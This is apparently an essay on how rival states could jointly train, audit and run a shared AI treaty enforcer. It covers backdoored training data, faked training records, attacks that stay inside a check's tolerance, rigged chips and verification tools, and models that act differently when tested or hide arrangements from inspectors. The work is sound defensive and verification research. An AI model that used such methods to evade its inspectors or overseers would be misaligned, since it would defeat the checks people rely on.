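Joint construction lets the two sides enforce a bargain, but they still have to choose one. In the prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs, A could insist on a plan in which B always cooperates and A defects two thirds of the time, which is worth about 4.33 to A and 1 to B. Both games can enforce that plan, but they can also enforce the reverse, 3 each, or almost anything in between. When a critic raised this, Dai replied that the aim was to eliminate courts, not bargaining, and that the proposal assumed AIs would have some way of reaching agreements.

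In Dai's 2008 message, what the joint machine does depends on the weights it uses to average the two sides' payoffs. With equal weights, it has both sides cooperate. If A's payoff has a weight above 0.6, it has A defect while B cooperates, which leaves B with 0, less than B could get by refusing to merge. Dai later preferred to choose the joint algorithm using cooperative game theory, because only a solution of that kind gives every party enough reason to join.

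No fixed weight reliably produces a deal between those two extremes, since the machine switches from one to the other at 0.6. The parties can instead choose the weight at random. A 60 per cent chance of a weight of 0.5 and a 40 per cent chance of 0.7 gives A 3.8 and B 1.8 on average.

Bargaining also gives each side a reason to bluff, which was Fearon's other explanation for war. Suppose A demands a larger share because it says it has a secret weapon. Showing B the weapon would destroy A's advantage. In one discussion of Dai's idea, a defender suggested that the two sides could agree on a way to check the claim, with B bound beforehand to concede more if it proved true. A critic replied that even knowing the weapon existed would help B prepare, and that A's secret might be a way of cheating on this kind of binding promise. So joint construction could solve Fearon's commitment problem but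 leave much of the information problem unsolved.

It might even encourage the parties to arm themselves before negotiating, since neither side will accept less than it can get without a deal. If A could raise its guaranteed payoff from 1 to 2, the most B could get from an enforceable deal would fall from 4.33 to 3.67.

### When the plan is a neural network

All of this assumes that the parties know what their joint plan will do. Marcellino objects in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform* that an AI's "source code" will probably be a neural network, and it is hard to prove things mathematically about neural networks. A commenter replies that this may not be true of superintelligent systems built much later.

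Leskelä makes a similar objection. AI has improved mainly through training in larger and more complex environments, and less through understanding the parts of thought, so advanced systems may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. They may even be worse than people at judging each other, because people share an evolutionary history that has adapted them to cooperate.

Leskelä allows that this might change. Systems that wanted to make deals could redesign themselves to be readable, so the first very capable AIs might be bad at making believable promises while their successors are good at it. But a system could secretly arrange something in the outside world before making itself readable, and an inspector who then read every line of its code would not find the arrangement.

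Rivals could also try to build a system without neural networks. *Constructability*, an essay on LessWrong, considers whether people could build advanced AI from plain code, with help from today's AI tools. Someone who asks an AI tool to write a short text-matching rule to use in place of a trained classifier is already doing this on a small scale.

But plain code can still be deceptive. The same essay cites as a warning the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that do something malicious. The 2015 contest asked for software that would check nuclear warheads under a disarmament treaty but secretly let one side pass off fakes.

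Two parties can easily check that they hold the same file, even if they can't interpret the network in it. That check is all the program that cooperates with exact copies needs. But rivals can't learn from it what the system would be worth to each of them, whereas the players in the merge game know that they each get 3 if both cooperate. To build a trained system together, the rivals would first have to agree on how to train it and then watch the training, so they would need a training method that neither could bias.

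### Several builders of similar skill

Leskelä proposes the jointly built arbitrator for systems that cannot read each other because they are too opaque. The arbitrator would not punish anyone, which might make it easier to accept.

Leskelä doesn't spell out why builders of similar capability could be confident that none of them had secretly biased the system, but the reason is presumably that anyone planting a Trojan would have to get it past all the other builders, who know roughly the same tricks. The number of builders therefore matters. If each watcher independently has an even chance of spotting a Trojan, one watcher will miss half of them, but four will miss only about 6 per cent. When only two rivals build the system, each has just one watcher. Adding builders also helps less if they all learned the trade the same way and have the same blind spots, and two of them might conspire against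 the rest.

Equal skill also isn't enough if hiding a Trojan is easier than finding one. Two equally clever programmers might each fool the other, and their joint system could end up with a Trojan from each. The argument holds only if people can usually find what others of the same skill have hidden. The Underhanded C Contest gives some reason to doubt this even for ordinary code.

Building an arbitrator together is also difficult because it has to be much more capable than the systems that build it. Leskelä doubts whether even that would let it read them directly. Researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of a tiny worm but still mostly can't explain how they work together. The arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on where each system came from and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. The builders would have a similar problem understanding the arbitrator. Even if they were equally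 skilled, they might both misunderstand it, agree on every step, and produce something that served neither of them.

The arbitrator would also be expensive. Leskelä notes that it would have to keep growing as the systems under it improved, and that the deals it made possible would have to be worth more than it cost. In Tomasik's example, the two factions gain 10 each from compromise, so together they would pay at most 20 for an arbitrator. The expense might be temporary if the parties no longer needed the arbitrator after making their most valuable commitments. Leskelä also sketches a cheaper scheme, in which systems that don't trust each other rely on intermediaries that both trust.

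### A partner who cannot follow the work

Two rival states may not have similar skill at building AI. Suppose the more skilled state explains each step of building the system, and the less skilled one watches and signs a record of it. At some steps, the less skilled state can confirm that the engineers followed the plan exactly but can't tell whether the plan was harmless. It is then inspecting the other state's work, even if the treaty calls it a co-builder.

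The weaker party may still understand most of the work, but a partner who can choose where to cheat will do so in the steps it doesn't understand. Suppose the weaker party has a 95 per cent chance of spotting a Trojan in the three quarters of the steps that it understands and a 30 per cent chance in the rest. The average is about 79 per cent, but the relevant rate is 30 per cent. At that rate, if discovery only leads back to the race, planting a Trojan is worth 85 to the stronger party, compared with 60 for honesty.

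Being present still lets the weaker party do things that an inspector of a finished system can't. It can see that nobody has added a step in private, and it can keep a record to study later, when its own experts have improved. It can also refuse to continue, and if it has a real right to reject any step it doesn't understand, the stronger party has to explain the step or find a simpler way to do the job.

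Using that right might make the system work less well. Suppose an advanced design has a 98 per cent chance of working, but the weaker party still sees a 20 per cent chance that it contains a Trojan. If a fair, working system is worth 60 and a rigged or broken one is worth 0, the design is worth about 47 to the weaker party, which would rather race and expect 50. A simpler design with a 90 per cent chance of working and a 3 per cent chance of a Trojan is worth about 52 to it. An honest stronger party would expect 54 from the simpler design instead of 59 from the advanced one, but either is better for it than no deal.

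The stronger party might also refuse because, with every explanation, it would teach its rival something about building AI. The rival could use that knowledge elsewhere, particularly if the deal later collapsed. The more unequal the two sides are, the more the weaker one has to learn before it can be a real partner, and the more the stronger one gives away.

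## Training a shared model so that neither side can bias it

Two rivals who train a neural network together can't tell from its weights whether it favours one of them, but they can control what produces the weights. Training is a calculation whose result depends on the data, the training code, random numbers and how the computers round their arithmetic. If the two sides agree on all of these beforehand, and each can repeat the calculation on its own machines, either can check whether the other has tampered with it. They still have to agree on what to train the network to do.

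### Settling what the words mean

Suppose a treaty forbids any "substantial" enlargement of a missile base. Diplomats often leave such words vague so that both sides can sign and argue about the meaning later. A shared system that monitors the base will have to apply some interpretation of "substantial" from its first day, and if it also controls enforcement, the side that dislikes the interpretation may be unable to resist. The specification must therefore state how the system should interpret disputed terms, or who will decide what they mean.

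*Treaty-Following AI* works through this problem for agents that each state keeps under its own control. Before taking an action, an agent looks for treaty provisions that the action might breach and considers the plausible readings of each. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of an arbitral body that the treaty designates. It then estimates the probability that the action is a breach, and refuses if this exceeds a level of acceptable legal risk, which the treaty can set.

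A shared enforcer could judge the parties' conduct in much the same way, but the parties might disagree about how much risk is acceptable. If A builds close to the limits of the treaty and B stays well inside them, a system that reports anything with a 30 per cent chance of being a breach will mostly report A.

An AI system can consult a much longer treaty than most officials would read, so the parties could write separate rules for individual bases or undersea cables and close likely loopholes in advance. However, *Treaty-Following AI* warns that a longer text can contain more contradictions, including ones a negotiator planted, and that some states can agree only on generalities. Treaties often have official versions in several languages, and agents that rely on different versions might interpret the treaty differently. A single shared model would avoid that problem, but it might still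 favour the language that made up more of its training data.

The parties could reduce these doubts by writing several hundred imaginary disputes, agreeing on the answers, and training the system on some of them. *Treaty-Following AI* similarly suggests that the parties test the system on cases until both accept its readings, even if they can't confirm how it reaches them. The parties would be unwise to rely on the system's explanations. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, AI models correctly described the method for identifying customary international law but had not used it.

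In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that a few years of work could probably produce AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements, but that this might be extremely difficult for much more capable systems.

### Data and code that both sides can examine

Each side needs a complete copy of the training data and the right to object to what is in it. The amount of data makes it hard to check. The company Gensyn trained a fairly small language model, Open-1B, on 400 billion tokens, or roughly 300 billion words. One person reading without a break would take more than 2,000 years to read them.

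*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several ways to check data on this scale. An inspector can look for unusual statistical patterns, see how well an existing model predicts the text, or have an AI model read it for anything suspicious. The inspector can also trace a sample of documents back to their sources. Tracing works best for old public collections, because newer ones could include material that someone put on the web to rig a future system. However, a model trained only on old data may perform worse.

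Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a small amount of tainted data can be enough to implant hidden behaviour. Reading a random sample of the data is therefore a weak defence. If 100 documents out of 100 million are tainted, an inspector who reads 100,000 at random has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing even one, and may not recognise it.

Each side could have the right to remove documents from the training data without giving a reason. This would help against planted material, but either side could also use it to bias the model. A, for example, might remove accounts of its own past violations. Some of the data won't be publicly available. A system that counts missiles needs pictures of real missiles, and B can't easily check A's pictures of its own missiles. B would do better to visit A's bases and take pictures itself.

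The training code is much shorter, and engineers on both sides can read all of it. They need to, because the code could do something other than train the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a program that appears to learn from the data but instead copies in finished weights hidden in that data. One remedy it suggests is requiring the code to have the standard structure of a training program, with the rule that updates the weights kept short, perhaps under 10,000 characters.

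### A seed that neither side can choose

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) cites research showing that someone who controls the starting weights or the data order can steer training or fake a record of it. Programs generate all these random choices from one number, the seed, so the parties need a seed that neither chose.

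They can get one by sealing numbers and then revealing them, as in the coin toss between programs. The procedure is called commit-and-reveal and relies on a hash function. This is a formula that turns any file into a short fingerprint, known as a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with that hash. In a small example, the seed is a single digit:

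1. A secretly picks 7 and B secretly picks 5. Each adds a long random string to its number and publishes the hash of the two together.
2. After both hashes are public, each side reveals its number and string, and the other checks that they give the published hash.
3. They add the numbers to get 12 and keep the last digit, so the seed is 2.

As in the coin toss, only one side needs to pick at random. Without the random strings, B could hash all ten digits to see which one matches A's hash. A real seed would be a far larger number.

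The side that reveals last can still cheat a little. Once B has seen A's 7, it knows the seed will be 2. If it dislikes that result, it can claim a technical fault and refuse to reveal its own number. Starting again would give B a second draw, which raises its chance of a result it likes from, say, 50 per cent to 75. Counting B's missing number as zero wouldn't help, because B could then choose between two seeds. The agreement should probably treat a failure to reveal as a breach.

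The parties also have to fix the data and code, by publishing hashes of them, before they draw the seed. Otherwise one side could wait for the seed and then propose data that has a special effect in the order the seed produces. Choi and colleagues addressed this by computing the seed from a hash of the data, so that changing one character would reshuffle all the data. Their method is designed for a single trainer, who also adds a number it chooses and so could try up to about four billion seeds. Two rivals could remove that freedom by combining the hash of the data with a number from commit-and-reveal.

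Different makes of chip normally produce different random numbers, even from the same seed. Donaghy and colleagues solved this by calculating each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so that every machine gets the same result.

### Recomputing the training record

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for rival states to check each other's training runs. The state that trains a model keeps a record of the training, including saved intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. An inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints, retrains from the earlier one on the data the record lists for that segment, and checks whether the result is close to the later one. The method builds on earlier work on how developers could prove they had trained a model themselves.

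Shavit proposed that inspectors do the recomputing in a neutral data centre that both sides trusted, so that limits on large training runs could be enforced without exposing trade secrets. Partners in a shared system are entitled to see the whole record anyway, so each can do the recomputing on its own machines.

Choi and colleagues then used GPT-2, a small language model, to test checks that need less computation. They found that a model briefly performs better on the data it has just trained on than on other data. An inspector can use 1 per cent of the data to test whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the right segment. This test and the fixed data order together took about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training. The test exposed invented checkpoints, segments in which the trainer had skipped some of the data, and records that joined two different runs.

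But inspectors can't test a model's memory of data they don't know about. When the researchers secretly added data to one segment, only the size of the change in the weights and a full recomputation of the segment revealed the addition. They acknowledged that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. Their method also could not yet detect inserted backdoors, which is a serious limitation for rivals who mainly fear them.

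Random recomputation has a similar weakness. If m of a record's K segments are false and an inspector recomputes n segments at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is roughly (1 − m/K)ⁿ when n is much smaller than K. The table gives exact detection rates for a record of 1,000 segments, assuming that recomputing a false segment always exposes it.

| False segments | 60 recomputed | 300 recomputed | 800 recomputed |
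|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 46% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 6% | 30% | 80% |

In Tomasik's example, a detection rate of 0.8 is enough to deter a cheat whose only penalty would be a return to the race. To catch someone who alters a single segment at that rate, each side would have to recompute 800 of the 1,000 segments. The parties should also choose which segments to check only after both have fixed the record by publishing its hash. Otherwise a cheat could put the false segment among those nobody would check.

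### Why two honest runs can disagree

Rounding complicates recomputing, because two machines can both run the training honestly and still get different answers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding the second 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep many more digits, but they split long sums into parts and add them in different orders. Training repeats such sums a huge number of times, so the differences accumulate. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tested recomputation on the later refinement of models and found that the errors stayed small but grew with the length of the segment.

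An inspector can allow for this by accepting results that are close enough. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) set the tolerance in *OVIG* by measuring how far honest runs differ on ten types of graphics chip. They compare gradients, the changes that training calls for in each weight, because later steps of the calculation can make tampering harder to see in the weights themselves. Their method caught every case of skipped data, outdated updates and other shortcuts that they tried.

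They also tested an attacker who knew the tolerance and stayed within it. This attacker got past the memory test of Choi and colleagues in at least one setting, but never changed the model's behaviour in the way it wanted. Checking randomly chosen segments in this way added 14.3 per cent to the computing needed for training.

These results are encouraging, but the method covers only tampering that shows up in the gradients. It also produces some false alarms, with at most 1.1 per cent of honest results failing the check, and below 0.5 per cent under fixed training conditions. If each honest segment had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of failing, a party that checked 100 of them would accuse an honest partner 39 per cent of the time.

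Su and colleagues have a committee do the checking and assume that most of its members are honest. With only two rivals, there is no majority to settle a disagreement. *TAO* (2025) partly solves this by narrowing a dispute about a neural network's calculation to a single operation. The two sides could then repeat that operation on many different machines, including some owned by neutral countries.

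The parties could instead make every machine give exactly the same answer. *Verde* (2025) does this by fixing the order in which machines do arithmetic. An earlier method calculated with extra digits and logged doubtful roundings for the inspector to copy. *Verde* objects that the extra digits don't always contain the error, and that the log took up 18 megabytes per training step for a model with 1.5 billion weights. The first objection seems more important, since the logs for even 85,000 steps would take up only about 1.5 terabytes. *Hawkeye* (2026) lets the inspector reproduce a graphics chip's rounding on an ordinary processor.

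Donaghy and colleagues showed with Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, that an entire training run can be repeated exactly. Anyone can repeat any step of the training on several makes of chip and get the same result to the last digit. The team published all the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash of the model's state at every step.

This exactness made training about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software, or nearly seven times slower with the hashing. The team therefore used much less training data than the developers of a comparable model did, and Open-1B did worse on standard tests. The most capable models are far larger, and nobody has trained one this way.

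Rivals with enough computing power could each train their own copy at the same time and compare hashes after every step, instead of sampling the record. A single altered step would then show up immediately. At Open-1B's speed, the two copies together would use as much computing power as about 13 ordinary runs, which may be reasonable for a system that is going to control weapons. Each side would also have a full copy of the weights, which it could study for weaknesses or train further for its own purposes.

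### Backdoors in the checking tools

If the parties also build the checking software together, one of them could rig that software instead of the model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn of "verification backdoors", which would let a state fake compliance whenever the jointly developed tool was used. In a shared training run, such a backdoor might make the software report a match for a segment that one side had altered.

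They think a backdoor would be much harder to hide in some types of tool than in others, and they propose developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to outsiders who find flaws. They still consider verification research one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together, because much of it reveals little about how to build more powerful AI. They regard shared computing infrastructure as riskier, partly because a partner could tamper with it. These are judgements about risk, and the paper doesn't test whether outsiders would find a backdoor that a state had hidden.

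Exact repetition also lets each side write its own checking program from the agreed description of the arithmetic, so that it never has to run the other's. A backdoor in B's program then can't make A's program report a match. A mistake in the description could still affect both programs, and both sides depend on chips and compilers that somebody else may have made.

### Test cases that each side chose in secret

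After training, the parties can test the model on cases that each side kept secret from the other during training. Each side writes its cases before training begins, along with the answers it thinks the specification requires, and publishes a hash of them. They then train the model, fix the final weights by publishing their hash, and reveal the cases.

The cases have to be secret so that the other side can't train the model to pass them. Publishing the hash first also stops a party that wants to escape the deal from searching the finished model for a strange input that it gets wrong and presenting this as a typical failure. A long enough search can usually find such an input.

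Some of the cases should come in pairs that differ only in which state did what. If the system classifies a new radar station as a breach when A builds it but not when B does, it is biased, unless the treaty gives the two states different obligations. Other failures will show that the parties disagree about the right answer. They would then have to return to the specification, but it is much better to discover the disagreement before the system has any power.

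If the model passes 300 cases without an error, the parties can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of cases of the same kind. This is little evidence against a Trojan whose trigger appears in none of the 300 cases. It is also weaker evidence if the model can recognise that it is being tested and behaves differently. Once a side has revealed a set of cases, it can't use them again to test a retrained model, so each side should seal several sets at the start.

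A party might prefer never to reveal its cases, because they show what it worries about. Shavit notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity secret, and thinks a cheater may hesitate if it doesn't know which tests to expect. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that would run only code both sides had approved and show neither side the other's secrets. They doubt existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined state.

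### What a matching record proves

If both sides recompute the whole record and get the same weights, they know that the agreed data, code and seed produced the model. Donaghy and colleagues point out that this audit can expose a backdoor that depends on undisclosed data, but doesn't remove bias from the data the developer declared. A Trojan in the agreed data will pass every recomputation, because both sides will reproduce it.

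This is still better than inspecting a finished network, because a cheater has to hide the Trojan in text and code that the other side can read, search and keep. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests saving this material until inspection methods improve. That might deter someone whose Trojan has to stay hidden for decades, but it would do little against someone who expects to win within a year.

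Joint training also can't ensure that the model is fair or safe. If most of the available writing about a disputed sea supports A's claim, the model may be biased towards A even if nobody tampered with anything. A model can also learn something neither side intended.

The guarantee is weakest for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The model's own attempts provide much of the training data, so the parties can't examine it all beforehand. Choi and colleagues excluded reinforcement learning from their method for that reason. The audit of Open-1B covers only the initial training, and Su and colleagues checked later refinement that used data fixed in advance. A system that has to carry out a treaty would probably need a lot of reinforcement learning.

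The parties will also have to retrain the system as weapons change or as they settle new disputes about the treaty. Every update gives each side another chance to introduce a Trojan, so even a small update needs the same checks as the original training. The parties may be tempted to skip these checks when an update is urgent, and one side might create the urgency on purpose.

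## Hardware, software tools and instruments that both sides can accept

Two rivals could train a fair model together and still end up with a shared system that favours one of them. If one side has rigged a satellite camera to send last year's pictures of its empty silos, the model will read the pictures correctly and report that the silos are empty, even if they have since been filled. A rigged compiler, the program that turns engineers' code into instructions for a chip, could add a Trojan that doesn't appear in the code the engineers read. A rigged chip could change the model's correct answer from "breach" to "no breach". The rivals therefore need equipment that both can accept, and the closest precedent is the instruments used to inspect nuclear warheads.

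### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

When a state promises to dismantle a warhead and presents a sealed container, inspectors want to know that the container doesn't hold a dummy. A detector can recognise plutonium by its radiation, but a full reading would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. So engineers have tried to build information barriers, devices that analyse the reading internally and show only a pass or a fail.

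The host, which owns the warhead, must be sure that the device leaks no secrets, while the inspector must be sure that a pass comes from a real measurement and not from a hidden switch. It is hard to satisfy both because the inspector's best way to look for a switch is to take the device apart after using it, and by then its memory may contain the host's secrets.

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, they first looked for a way of measuring that couldn't extract secrets, but found none. They settled on a box that would use green or red lights to show whether a container held plutonium, whether it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as American and Russian weapons do, and whether the mass was above an agreed minimum.

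The parties also had to decide who would supply the box, and *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes why this was difficult. If the agency supplied it, the host would examine it by undisclosed methods, and might reject it without giving a reason or never return it. If the host accepted it, the agency would have to make sure that the host hadn't tampered with it in the meantime. The three parties eventually agreed to design, manufacture and test the equipment together, and to keep checking it together afterwards. But new governments in Washington and Moscow had less interest in the project, and ended it before the parties could carry out this plan.

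The project's final report found "no technical problem" that would stop the agency from doing the job, which seems generous. *Progress of the AVNG System* describes a prototype that Russian scientists built with support from two American weapons laboratories, and Mayhew reports that demonstrations of it satisfied Russian security officials. But the agency's inspectors would still have needed to authenticate the system themselves, because they would have had to rely on its lights.

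One technique in *AVNG authentication features* is to have inspectors measure unclassified items as well. If they know what is in an item, they can tell whether the reading is right. This would expose a faulty device, but not a switch that the host uses only when a real warhead is inside. Similarly, ordinary tests of an AI model miss a Trojan because they don't include the input that triggers it.

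### Joint design between Britain and Norway

In 2007, Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began designing an information barrier together. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a battery-powered device, made from ordinary commercial parts, that checks whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium is above an agreed threshold. The team tested it on plutonium in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014.

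The two countries concluded that joint design can help create confidence and should include a thorough written specification. They also stressed that their device was a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

They also ran mock inspections, and one in 2010 showed why a good instrument isn't enough. Norwegians played the inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site. For security reasons, the hosts wouldn't give them building plans or explain how the containers were made. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge how well the seals would work or whether the host could fool a detector from outside, and they left without a suitable inspection plan. A shared system would have the same weakness if A controlled the buildings housing the system's sensors.

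The two governments distinguish trust, a belief about another party's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. States that hardly trust each other can still be confident that they would notice cheating, which is the most that rivals can reasonably expect from shared equipment.

### An inspection device with a processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that about thirty years of work on information barriers had not produced one that satisfied both host and inspector. They blamed the electronics, because designers had praised simplicity but mostly used complex parts. One American device, for example, ran Windows XP.

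Kütt and Glaser instead built a prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Modern processors have billions of transistors, the tiny switches that chips are made of. The Apple IIe's processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237, which leaves little room for hidden functions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its whole circuit and built a copy from separate parts. It is also implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw in it to defeat a warhead detector that nobody had yet imagined.

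The prototype compares an object's radiation with a template, a recording from an object that both sides accept as genuine. It counts 262,144 gamma rays over two or three minutes, sorts them into 12 energy bands and calculates how far the counts differ from the template. Kütt and Glaser tried it 150 times on a cobalt source that matched the template and 150 times with a little caesium added, and the two sets of results were clearly distinct. The whole program took up about 4,000 bytes, short enough for a suspicious engineer to check every instruction.

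This shows that the old processor is powerful enough, but not that two nuclear powers would accept it, since the tests used laboratory sources and no adversary tried to cheat. Factories still make the 6502, so a host could put a new, altered chip in an old-looking case. Kütt and Glaser planned to study how to confirm a chip's design with X-rays or prove its age. Their add-on circuit boards also contain more modern parts.

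Another approach is to limit the secret information that reaches the electronics. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an apparatus that sends neutrons through the warhead and a mask whose composition the inspectors don't know. The inspectors can compare a warhead with the template without learning the warhead's design, because they can't separate its effect from the mask's. The electronics pass on only simple signals at chosen energies, whereas earlier versions recorded the full spectrum.

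### The chips that AI needs

An old processor can't run a modern AI model. Even if a 6502 had enough memory and managed 10,000 multiplications a second, it would need almost two days to produce one word with Open-1B, the small model whose training anyone can repeat exactly. The parties would have to use advanced chips, which are much harder to check.

According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, no known method can map the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it. An inspector also can't prove that two chips are identical, so taking one apart doesn't show that another is safe. The parties could watch the chips being made, but the leading manufacturers depend on trade secrets that an observer might learn. Simpler chips are easier to inspect, but they are slower.

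Harack and colleagues therefore suggest using small, simple devices that both sides can check to monitor the fast chips they can't. For example, a device could record everything that goes into and out of a sealed rack of AI chips. If the model's arithmetic is exactly repeatable, each side could then rerun the inputs on its own chips and compare the outputs. A rigged chip could still miscalculate, but the other side would notice. This only works if the record is complete and someone compares the results before the system acts on them, since some actions, such as a missile launch, can't be undone.

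### A design in which every choice needs a reason

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rival states could trust a small security processor attached to each AI chip. The processor would confirm what the chip was doing and might refuse forbidden work. The states could adopt an existing design after international review, but reviewers might miss a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie think a weakness would be harder to hide if the states designed the processor together and had to justify each choice to one another.

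The National Security Agency has been suspected of weakening two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The agency helped to choose some of the tables of numbers in DES without explaining them. People suspected a backdoor for years, until researchers found that the tables protected the cipher against a kind of attack that the agency had kept secret. The agency also favoured a short key, which did make the cipher weaker. Outsiders couldn't tell the helpful choice from the harmful one. A rule requiring a public reason for every choice would have exposed the problem at once.

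The rule also helps the weaker party, which can ask why a number is 17 and not 16 even if it cannot find a flaw in the design. A skilled cheat might still invent a convincing reason for a bad choice. Designers also often choose between equally good options for no particular reason, so the parties should settle those choices by a joint random draw, like the one that produces the training seed.

A sound chip design helps only if the factory follows it. Aarne and Petrie propose that each major bloc keep someone at the factory, that someone other than the manufacturer test the chips, and that the manufacturer not know which chips will go to which testing centre. But deciding whether a scanned chip matches its design is a basic step in such checks, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists it as an unsolved research problem.

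### Two processors that must agree

Aarne and Petrie suggest that, if the blocs can't work together on a design, each should make its own security processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed. B could then rely on the device without trusting A's processor, because a Trojan in that processor would produce a mismatch. A third country could rely on it too, as long as it believed the two blocs weren't conspiring. Aarne and Petrie expect the duplication to be affordable if the security parts are cheap compared with the AI chip.

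Honest processors will also disagree sometimes. Suppose each gives a wrong yes-or-no answer 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens about 2 per cent of the time (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). Both are wrong once in 10,000 answers, and nobody notices because they agree. The pair makes far fewer unnoticed errors than a single processor, but it has an 86 per cent chance of locking at least once in 100 answers. Real processors must be much more reliable than this to be usable in pairs.

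Locking also creates an opportunity for sabotage. If A is about to break the treaty, it can switch off the enforcer by making its own processor give a wrong answer. The parties would have to agree on a fallback that doesn't reward this, such as giving control to a neutral country until they find the cause. A third processor from a neutral supplier would let the device follow the majority, though A could then try to corrupt the neutral supplier.

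The part that compares the two outputs also needs protection. Aarne and Petrie propose putting it inside nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc, so that A would have to get through B's enclosure as well as its own. Where each bloc keeps its own AI chips, they suggest that A make the enclosures for B's chips and B make those for A's, since each has good reason to make an enclosure that the other can't open. Aarne and Petrie wouldn't use this exchange for the security processors themselves, because A could put a flaw in B's processors that let it shut down B's chips.

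An enclosure made by A could still have a weakness that only A knows. This matters less if A can't get near the chips inside it, so the scheme works best when each side guards its own building. A single shared system in one place would need guards from both sides.

### Do separately made versions fail separately?

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is right only if the two processors make errors independently. Harack and colleagues make the same assumption when they multiply a 20 per cent chance of getting past one check by a 5 per cent chance of getting past another to get 1 per cent. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested this assumption for software.

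Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities, working separately, write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from a set of radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions made no errors, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the inputs.

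If the errors had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on roughly 130 inputs. They actually failed together on 1,255, and in two cases eight versions failed at once. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and students who had never met made mistakes in the same places.

Redundancy still helped a good deal. On average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while two versions picked at random failed together on about 13. If the failures had been independent, that number would have been less than one. The students were working on a small problem from one specification, so the result can't be used to estimate how often chips made by rival states would fail together. Those states' engineers might think less alike than the students did, or they might have learned from the same textbooks.

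The experiment matters for the two processors because shared errors make the pair lock less often, so it looks more reliable than it is. If each processor is still wrong 1 per cent of the time, but half of those errors are on the same inputs, the two disagree only 1 per cent of the time instead of 2. But the chance that both are wrong rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200.

Knight and Leveson studied honest mistakes, but a cheat could exploit them. If A finds an input on which B's engineers have made a mistake in A's favour, it can build its own processor to make the same mistake, without having to corrupt B's. Such mistakes are more likely in the hard parts of the specification. To reduce this risk, the parties could write the specification in a form that a computer can check for gaps, and both teams could test their processors heavily on the difficult cases.

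### Taking devices apart at random

Inspectors can't take apart a device that has measured a warhead, but they can take apart others like it beforehand. Suppose the parties have made 20 copies of a device, and the host has confirmed that none of them leaks secrets. The inspector then chooses ten at random to take away and dismantle, and the host can't know in advance which ones.

If the host has rigged four of the 20, all four escape detection only if the inspector picks ten from the 16 unrigged ones. That happens in 8,008 of the 184,756 possible selections, or about 4.3 per cent. This assumes that dismantling a rigged device always reveals the rigging. If the inspector recognises it only half the time, the chance rises to 31 per cent.

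A single rigged device, like a single false segment in a training record, is much harder to catch, and it escapes half the time. The risk then depends on how many devices the parties use. If they need only one and choose it at random, they have a 5 per cent chance of picking the rigged one. If they use all ten that are left, and one rigged device is enough to do the damage, the cheat succeeds half the time.

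Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing about one in every thousand finished chips. The sample has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip if a cheat has altered 1,000, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if it has altered one. They point out that a single altered chip might be enough to steal a powerful model, although a cheat would need many to train one in secret. They would therefore also assign finished chips to customers at random, so that a cheat couldn't count on getting the altered ones.

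Nuclear inspectors faced a similar choice about how large a diversion they could risk missing. Shea writes that the Trilateral Initiative's working group planned its sampling on the view that diverting about 1 per cent of the monitored material could be strategically important. The parties to a shared AI system would need to set their own threshold, which might be a single chip.

### A compiler can hide what no source code contains

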